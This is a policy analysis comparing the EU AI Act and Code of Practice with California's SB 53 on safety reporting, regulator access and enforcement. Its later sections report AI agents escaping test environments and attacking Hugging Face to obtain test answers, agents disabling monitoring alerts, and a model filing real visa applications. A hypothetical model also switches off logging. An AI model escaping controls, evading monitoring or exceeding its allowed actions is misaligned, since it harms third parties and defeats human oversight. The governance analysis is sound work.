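The Act applies basic documentation duties to every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It applies its safety duties only to models with **systemic risk**. The law's text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

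That definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it is much broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A model that could manipulate millions of voters might pose a systemic risk without endangering anyone's life.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so the class can include models that are too small for California's. The Act also has no revenue test, so a start-up with a model in this class has the same safety duties as Google.

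Exceeding the EU's computing threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A European Commission question-and-answer page lists the criteria, which include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A highly capable model that needed little computing power could therefore come under the EU's safety rules, while SB 53 would not cover it until legislators changed the definition.

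### What the Act itself requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not amend the articles relevant here, which are Articles 53 (documentation), 55 (systemic risk) and 78 (confidentiality). It took effect on 27 July and postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

The regulation did change the legal standing of codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act, and instead assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes that assessment. According to the regulation's preamble, such codes have "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. A company could therefore follow the Code of Practice closely and still be found to have broken the law.

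The current text of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, covering the model's design, training and evaluation results. Developers must also give companies that build products on the model a separate account of its capabilities and limits. A firm making a medical chatbot, for example, needs to know if the underlying model handles drug doses badly. Freely licensed open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose systemic risk.

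The public gets a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, a developer names the large public datasets it used and, in most cases, the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A newspaper could use the list to check whether a developer had copied its site, but the list does not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

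Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk: testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, and protecting the model from attack. None requires the developer to publish its findings. The safety report for the regulator comes from the Code, not from Article 55.

| Information | Who receives it | When | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
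| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request | Act |
| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | On request, within 14 days under the Code | Act |
| Summary of training content | The public | By release | Act |
| Serious-incident report | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Act |
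| Safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of the company confirming it | Code |
| Model Report | AI Office | By release, with a possible short delay | Code |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Report | The public, where necessary | No deadline | Code |

The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

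### The Model Report

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter agrees to write a Safety and Security Model Report on each such model before placing it on the EU market.

In the report, the developer has to justify the release by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed and what foreseeable conditions would make that conclusion wrong. It also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because it cannot carry out a cyberattack lasting more than an hour without human help, the company should state that longer autonomous attacks would undermine this argument, so the AI Office would know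 what to watch for.

The Code also requires a signatory to give the AI Office the evidence behind its conclusion, including all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and an explanation of how it ran and scored each test. The signatory must compare the danger with safeguards in place to the danger when testers try to draw out the model's full abilities, and describe each safeguard and its limitations.

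These claims are easier to check because the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a model scored zero on a virology test because the testing software kept crashing, the score would look reassuring, but the samples would probably show error messages instead of wrong answers. Five samples would often miss a rarer fault. If the software crashed in one run out of ten, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that none of the five samples showed a crash.

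In the report, the developer also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave. It must also report discoveries that change the broader understanding of risk, such as a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. This information would be valuable to competitors, which is one reason companies would resist publishing the whole document.

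### Delivery and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The company can't redact the report unless a national security law requires redaction. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version containing the justification for release and any changes to the wider risk picture.

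The Code gives the AI Office much more to read than SB 53 gives Cal OES, but the AI Office does not have to approve the model before launch. Its staff might not open a report of several hundred pages until customers are already using the model, and under the 15-day rule the test results might arrive three weeks after release.

A developer must update its Model Report after launch if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, whereas a transparency report under SB 53 is final at launch. New tools, further training, a serious incident or evidence that the original tests were unsound could all undermine that case. If the developer deliberately makes such a change, for instance by letting the model operate a customer's computer unattended, it must complete a new assessment before offering the change to customers.

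A company must also update its reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. For example, it doesn't need to update a report if the model's capabilities, behaviour and uses haven't changed since the last one, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The company must send each updated report to the AI Office within five business days and include a list of what changed.

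### How the Code treats outside evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the independent evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty.

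In the Model Report, the company must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements permit, explain why it chose the evaluators, and describe the access and resources they had. If it used no evaluators, it must show that one of the two exceptions applied. The AI Office could therefore see, for example, that an evaluator had six days with a model and no access to a version without safeguards, and give the findings less weight.

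Evaluators decide whether to publish their own work, and the company doesn't have to endorse it. Confidentiality agreements could still weaken the rule, because the company often writes them. A company might agree with an evaluator to keep the report private, then tell the AI Office that it cannot share it. The AI Office would at least know that the evaluation had happened and could use its legal powers to request the report.

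After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models. This lets people other than the company's chosen testers look for dangers, although the company still sets the criteria for access.

### What reaches the public

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, a signatory publishes summarised versions of its framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

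The condition can be read in two ways. A company could argue that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk. Opponents could reply that hospitals, banks, software firms and independent researchers also need to know about a model's dangers to reduce them. A bank, for example, cannot prepare for AI-assisted attacks using a report that only regulators have seen. The wording better supports the second reading because it refers to assessing and mitigating risks without limiting who does so. The rule would also have no purpose if the private report always made publication unnecessary. However, the company makes the initial decision about whether to publish, and the Code sets no deadline for publication.

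A signatory can remove material from the public version if publishing it would weaken the signatory's safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require it to mark or explain each omission, so readers may struggle to tell whether a summary is short because the assessment was simple or because much of it was removed. The AI Office has the unredacted version and could compare the two.

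Developers don't have to publish a safety summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already gone through the full process. This saves them from repeating themselves about minor variants. But the public might see no summary for a widely used new model if its developer can show that an older one was at least as dangerous.

### Internal use and the months before release

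The EU has no counterpart to California's separate internal-use summary. Instead, the developer must describe in the Model Report how it has used the model internally, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If engineers used a model to write training code for its successor, the AI Office should learn that from the report when the model goes on sale.

Some duties begin earlier. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, likewise states that companies are expected to give notice when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Signatories must also run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after a given amount of training or when staff access widens.

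The AI Office can therefore know about a model months before its release. It does not automatically receive the early test results, because the full Model Report is due only when the developer places the model on the market. If a company uses a model internally for eight months before selling it, the report might arrive eight months after the risk began.

It is much less certain whether the safety duties cover a model that a company never sells. One argument for covering it is that Article 55 includes systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble exempts some models used for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. A dangerous model can also do harm inside a company, so excluding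 it would leave a large gap.

The opposing argument relies on the Act's binding articles, which carry more weight than its preamble. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, a laboratory that keeps a model permanently in-house has not placed it on the market and owes no Model Report.

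The Commission's July 2025 guidelines narrow the disagreement. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run (the first and usually largest stage of training) and count later development by the same company as part of the same model. If a company already sells one version and tests a stronger one built from the same run, it is hard to call the stronger one an unmarketed research model. The exemption more plausibly covers a successor from a new run, until that successor is released.

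This became a practical question in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned how far the regulator's powers extend in such cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who thought the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has settled the question, and the Digital Omnibus did not change the wording.

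### Signatories and everyone else

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Microsoft also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which still commits it to the Model Report and Measure 10.2. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, were not on the Commission's original list of signatories either.

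A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55 it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may get more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

A company that hasn't signed the Code might still send the AI Office something close to a Model Report, since it would have to prove in some other way that it had assessed its risks. It has no similar reason to publish one. The Act requires it to publish only a summary of its training content, so it could satisfy the regulator in private and lawfully tell the public nothing about its model's dangers.

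A company that signs the Code can later withdraw. Failing to meet a measure in the Code is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act. If a company did not deliver a promised Model Report, that would still be strong evidence that it had not properly documented its risk assessment, and the Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

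### Who may see what the AI Office holds

*Article 78*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires officials to respect the confidentiality of information they collect under the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests, among other things. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

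The article leaves officials free to exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if a suitable confidentiality arrangement exists. If a Model Report revealed an urgent weakness, the AI Office could alert national authorities without publishing the report.

A critique from Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 only appears to balance trade secrets against regulators' needs, and calls for access on confidential but enforceable terms. It quotes a clause about not hindering effective enforcement, but the enacted article contains no such clause. The concern is weaker for general-purpose models than for AI regulation overall, because other articles give the AI Office express powers to obtain documents, and Article 78 mostly governs how the office handles them afterwards. A company could still use the "strictly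 necessary" limit to contest a broad request.

Article 78 is not a blanket exemption from public access. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, any EU citizen or resident can, without giving a reason, request documents that the Commission holds. This includes documents the Commission received, so the law covers a Model Report sent to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply.

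Suppose a journalist asks for the Model Report on a popular chatbot's model. The Commission would normally consult the developer, but the developer has no veto. It would then test the contents against the regulation's exceptions:

- It must refuse access to passages whose release would undermine public security. No public interest, however strong, can override this exception.
- It must refuse access to passages whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.
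- The same balance applies to passages whose release would undermine an inspection, investigation or audit.

If an exception covers only part of the document, the Commission must release the rest. It would almost certainly withhold a method for getting past a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents, or details of an unreleased training technique. It would have difficulty withholding a finding that the developer had already published in its own summary. The hardest passages to decide on would be those describing something like a safety test that a company failed and never disclosed. Embarrassment alone is not a protected interest, but the company might argue that the result revealed how it trains its models.

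The EU's courts have allowed the Commission to presume that certain classes of documents, such as files on cartels, mergers and state subsidies, are confidential without examining each document. If the AI Office opened a formal investigation into a developer, it could reasonably claim the same presumption for the investigation file while the case continued.

Routinely submitted Model Reports are more like the studies that drug companies send to medicines regulators. In two 2020 judgments, *PTC Therapeutics* and *MSD Animal Health*, the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decisions to release such studies with limited redactions. The companies had not shown specifically how publication would harm them. Those rulings would help someone requesting a Model Report, although they allowed the agency to examine documents one by one and did not forbid it from presuming confidentiality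 in other cases.

In a case about AI, by contrast, the public-interest argument failed. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to test automated lie detection at borders. The General Court annulled part of the refusal in 2021 because some of the withheld material fell outside the exception for commercial interests. But it did not accept that public concern about the technology overrode the companies' commercial interests in the rest, and the Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

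The journalist would probably receive a heavily redacted report, which is less than researchers would want. But the Commission must give a reason for withholding each part or justify a presumption that covers the whole report, and a court can review its reasons. SB 53, by contrast, exempts every internal-use summary in advance. The EU's rule on deleting data also limits access, because the Commission cannot release a document it no longer has.

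### The AI Office's powers

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

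These powers make a Model Report much more valuable. Staff who doubt a claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks can ask for the full test records, then test the model if the answer doesn't satisfy them. They can also draw on the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects a model poses a systemic risk.

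The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the same ceiling. The 3 per cent limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, as well as for breaking a safety duty.

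The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers, including the power to enter a company's premises in the EU and question its staff. These powers apply when the Office supervises AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. The inspection power does not extend to models in general, so it gives the Office no clear authority to enter a laboratory that is only testing an unreleased model.

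### How the AI Office has used them

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss how a company assesses its risks. It had held these for a year before its formal powers began. The Commission expected the dialogues to intensify afterwards, with formal measures available if they weren't enough. The dialogues let companies correct a weak report without a public dispute, but outsiders can't see what officials asked for or accepted.

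The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

The more contentious requests concerned the models that had escaped from tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them inadequate and formally asked for more. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question was whether companies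 ran models in environments the models could not escape.

By early December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

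## What would the public and the regulator learn about one model under each system?

The AI Office would learn far more about a new model than Cal OES would, but only California's law guarantees the public a safety summary by the time the model is released. Larch, the imaginary model whose transparency report could be sparse or detailed, illustrates both points.

Suppose Larch exceeds both computing thresholds, and its developer also sells it in the EU and has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. As before, the biological trial found a gain of 7 percentage points, below the developer's danger threshold of 20, and an outside evaluator spent six days testing only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

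The developer also knows some things that its customers don't. A filter meant to block dangerous biology questions misses more of them in Icelandic than in English. In a persuasion test, Larch changed some volunteers' political opinions. While working for the company's own engineers, Larch switched off a logging tool three times to finish jobs sooner. It did not try to deceive anyone, so this was not a critical safety incident, but the company assessed whether the behavior could lead to a catastrophe.

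In the table, "must" means the developer has a duty to provide the information, at least in summary. "May" means disclosure depends on a condition or on someone else's choice. "Need not" means the developer has no duty to provide the information but can volunteer it.

| Information about Larch | California public | Cal OES | EU public | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Must | Need not | Need not | Must |
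| Result of the biological trial | Must, in summary | Need not | May: a high-level account, if publication is necessary | Must, in full |
| The trial's method and sample outputs | Need not | Need not | Need not | Must |
| Outside evaluator's report | May, if the evaluator publishes it; the developer must disclose only the extent of involvement | Need not | May, if the evaluator publishes it | Must, if it is available and confidentiality terms allow |
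| The filter's weakness in Icelandic | Need not, unless leaving it out would make another statement misleading | Need not | Need not | Must |
| Why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable | Need not | Need not | Need not | Must |
| The switched-off logging tool | Probably need not | Must, in summary | Need not | Must, if relevant to systemic risk |
| Result of the persuasion test | Need not | Need not | May, if publication is necessary | Must |
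| Sources of training data | Must, under a separate law | Need not | Must, in summary | Must, in outline; more on request |
| Security of the model weights | Must, as general practices in the framework | Need not | May, if publication is necessary | Must, including every measure in place |

The AI Office receives information on all ten rows, while Cal OES receives it on only one. The developer has a firm duty to inform the California public on four rows and the EU public on one. Choosing different rows would change these counts, but probably not which regulator or which public learns more.

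The row on intended uses covers information that any customer could find on a product page, but SB 53 makes publishing it compulsory. The Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) only encourages signatories to consider publishing their model documentation.

California's public learns about a model's training data through AB 2013, not SB 53. *AI Trends for 2026*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, explains that AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish the sources of their datasets, the types of data and their use of synthetic data. According to the Legislature's digest of SB 53, this duty applies to systems available to the public in California, so a model sold only to a few banks might be exempt.

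### The biological trial

A Californian might read only that Larch "reached no threshold". Cal OES has no right to more than that sentence, and its staff would have to find it on the company's public website. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the company must give the AI Office the scores, the method and sample outputs.

How much the result shows depends on the method. The trial measured a gain of 7 points with 30 people in each group, and the precision of that figure depends on how widely individual scores varied. If the standard deviation was 20 points, the data are consistent with a true gain of about −3 to 17 points, and the developer can be fairly confident that Larch is below the threshold of 20. If it was 30 points, the range is about −8 to 22, and Larch might be above the threshold. A company could publish the same sentence about the 7-point gain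 in either case.

The AI Office could work out which case applied, or request the data it needed to do so. A reader in California could work it out only if the developer chose to publish the detailed version of its report.

### The filter and the outside evaluator

Under the Code, the developer must describe each safeguard's limitations to the AI Office, so the filter's weakness in Icelandic belongs in the Model Report. The developer can reasonably withhold the name of the language from the public, because publishing it would tell people how to get past the filter. But Cal OES doesn't learn of the weakness either, although it could keep the information confidential. When safety information about a released model is too sensitive to publish, California has no channel for it unless the problem also appears in internal use or causes a critical safety incident.

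The two regulators would also learn different things about the evaluator's six days of access. METR (2026), in a guide to frontier AI laws updated in July, notes that the Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. The Model Report would show the AI Office how far Larch's developer fell short, whereas a thin transparency report would omit the six days.

Outsiders may get another chance after the release, because signatories normally owe independent evaluators free access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If an evaluator reported the filter's weakness on 1 March, the public could ordinarily read about it by mid-April. SB 53 gives outside evaluators no comparable access or right to publish.

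### The switched-off logging tool

This is the only row in which the developer must send Cal OES anything. It assessed a catastrophic risk from internal use, so it has to send a summary of that assessment on its usual filing schedule.

The AI Office would probably learn about the episodes from the Model Report. The report must cover the versions of a model in use as well as those on sale, and the Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. The report must also include any information relevant to understanding the developer's risk analysis. A developer could argue that three switched-off logs have little bearing on systemic risk, but that would be hard to defend after it had studied whether they could lead to a catastrophe.

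### Division by subject and division by depth

In the EU, the public and the regulator mainly differ in how much detail they get. If the developer publishes a safety summary of Larch, the summary condenses a report that the AI Office already has. An official can compare the two to check whether the summary leaves out anything important.

California divides information by subject. The public transparency report covers the released model, and the confidential internal-use summary covers the company's own use of its models. Neither is a summary of the other, so an official at Cal OES can't use the confidential document to check most of what the developer told the public. If Larch's developer misreported the biological trial, the agency would have no more evidence of it than the public would.

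California's duty to publish at release is firmer than the Code's because it has a deadline and applies whether or not the developer thinks publication is necessary.

California's approach has the advantages that the state holds fewer secrets that someone could steal, and that journalists, rivals and researchers can all examine the public report. But they see only summaries. The AI Office has enough material to check properly, although few others can do this work if its staff are busy or make a mistake.

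Neither system follows its pattern perfectly. California's published frameworks publicly address part of the subject of internal use, and the AI Office receives information that the public summary need not include, such as the developer's plans for improving Larch.

### Can one document serve both laws?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its EU framework. The full EU framework still goes to the AI Office. In December 2025, Anthropic presented its Frontier Compliance Framework as its way of meeting SB 53's publication requirement.

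OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both SB 53's catastrophic risk and the EU's broader category. Its definition gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as examples but omits serious injuries, which also count towards SB 53's threshold. The omission may make no practical difference, because these are only examples and the document elsewhere refers to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

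The treatment of internal use could matter more. OpenAI applies the document's risk processes to models it has released and "in some cases internally", where a model might circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use generally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a weapon would create such a risk even if the model never evaded any control.

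The joint document also shows how much detail a public summary can leave out. It sets three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, a risk OpenAI calls exploratory. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI may have set them in the full framework, but only the AI Office could check whether it did.

One system card could serve as both SB 53's transparency report and the EU's public summary. Larch's developer would include SB 53's eleven items, add high-level accounts of its safeguards and the wider range of risks the EU covers, and publish the card by the release date. SB 53 would also require it to explain any redactions.

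European readers would benefit from SB 53, because anyone can read a report on a public website. The law would require the developer to publish a summary of Larch's catastrophic risks at release, even if the developer thought the Code did not require one. It would not guarantee readers any information about the persuasion test, which falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The full Model Report could in theory also be a single public document, because the Code allows a signatory to deliver it through a publicly accessible link. But publishing the unredacted version would reveal the weak filter and the company's development plans, so Larch's developer would almost certainly write two versions.

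### Could the EU report fill California's gap?

The Model Report contains most of the information about a released model that Cal OES lacks. Larch's developer could send the agency a copy, but SB 53 doesn't require it to and might make the company reluctant to volunteer one. A Model Report about a product on sale doesn't clearly fall into any of the classes that SB 53 exempts from the Public Records Act, so Cal OES might need another legal ground to withhold it from a journalist.

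The Attorney General could still seek the company's copy of the Model Report during a lawsuit. If the public report claimed that Larch's safeguards had no known weaknesses, and the Model Report showed that the filter failed in Icelandic, the two together would be strong evidence of a misleading statement. But the lawsuit would have to begin first, probably because of a leak or a whistleblower.

Material about internal use would be easier to share. Delaney and colleagues designed their guide so that one report could serve California, New York and the EU. A company could send that report to Cal OES as its internal-use summary and also attach it to the Model Report. Cal OES would then receive much more than SB 53 requires, and the summaries' exemption from public records disclosure would probably cover the whole report.

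### Where the published comparisons disagree

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures, including a safety framework, that recur in American and international frontier AI legislation, and calls them an emerging global baseline. The law firm Freshfields, in *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025), sees similar categories of duty, but describes the EU's rules as prescriptive, with required submissions to regulators, and California's as centred on higher-level public documents.

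Both descriptions are fair. CSIS compares the kinds of measures governments have adopted, and at that level the two systems look alike. Freshfields focuses more on who receives the documents and how detailed they are, which matters more to someone trying to learn about Larch.

Freshfields also concludes that companies complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models will be "well-positioned" to meet SB 53. That is true of the public report, since a company with a Model Report has already done most of the work for it. But the note does not mention the internal-use summaries, which companies must file separately with Cal OES. It also compares California's incident deadlines with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, whereas METR uses the Code's deadlines, which can be as short as two days for models like Larch.

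A disagreement about testing has larger consequences. METR's guide states that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and mitigate the listed risks, but Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's plan. METR supports its view in a note on Illinois's similar law, arguing that a developer required to disclose the assessments its framework calls for, and their results, must carry them out.

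That reasoning also applies to SB 53, but only to the assessments that the developer promises in its framework. The Code sets a higher minimum for signatories, including state-of-the-art tests and an estimate of how likely and severe each harm would be.

### Cases that fit the contrast less well

A firm duty to publish can still produce very little information. If Larch's developer wrote the thin report for California, and another developer chose to publish a long summary under the Code, European readers would learn more about the second developer's model than about Larch. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. More detailed frameworks could make transparency reports more informative, because the reports summarise the assessments that the frameworks call for.

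The entries in the AI Office's column also depend heavily on the developer having signed the Code. If the company withdrew, it might still send the AI Office much the same evidence, but only SB 53 would guarantee that the public learned anything about Larch's dangers.

California and the EU could treat a modified model differently. Suppose the developer gives Larch further training and sells the result as Larch Lite. If the change is substantial, California requires another transparency report, however safe the new version is. The Code requires no public summary if Larch Lite is similarly safe to an approved reference model. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can also be a reference, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This applies even if the AI Office never received a report on that model.

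The two laws don't always cover the same models. The AI Office could receive a full Model Report on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, while SB 53 would require nothing. If a developer trained a much larger model but never sold it, Cal OES might receive a summary while the AI Office received nothing.

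## Did the split work in the 2026 incidents, and how would proposed changes alter it?

Neither SB 53's public reports nor its confidential summaries gave warning of the best-known AI incident of 2026, and they probably could not have. In July, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the models, so it did not have to publish a transparency report on them. State officials said the break-in fell below the threshold for a critical safety incident report. A confidential summary of risks from internal use might have reached Cal OES ten weeks later, or might not have mentioned the break-in. Most of the changes proposed since then would give the state more information or make the documents more reliable, but would not clearly give the public more information about internal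 use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack. Its set of policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, says the models had reduced safeguards during these "internal cybersecurity evaluations" so the company could test them fully. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

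About 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to court papers described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents ran on just two models, since a developer can run many agents on one model at once. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, and the company found no effect on other customer material.

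OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the agents had been breaking out for months, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did.

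OpenAI and California's complaint both describe the experimental model as being in internal testing, which is not deployment under SB 53. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced a joint demand by several states, instead describes OpenAI as having released the model. A release would probably have required a transparency report.

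### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

Section 22757.11 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

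The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is clearly correct for most of the law's list of reportable incidents. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk includes, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

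The clause on deception is less clear. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill, so the break-in is not excluded merely because it happened during a test. To apply the clause, the Attorney General would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just got past a barrier, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page introducing a bill to amend SB 53, calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the threshold.

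A later disclosure by OpenAI fits the clause better. Boone reports that in early October the company said agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, and in a way that raised catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to tell Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

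The injury requirement makes reporting depend partly on luck. Suppose the same agents had broken into a hospital's network and disrupted a ward, injuring a patient. OpenAI's loss of control would have been no worse, but it would have been reportable. An official who wants to prevent such an injury would also want to know about a loss of control that injured no one.

Smaller failures also fall outside the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the federal government, but nothing in SB 53 clearly required it to tell California.

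Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. That test requires only increased risk, whereas three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The break-in would have had a better chance of qualifying under SB 1047, though OpenAI could have disputed whether a search for test answers increased the risk of a critical harm.

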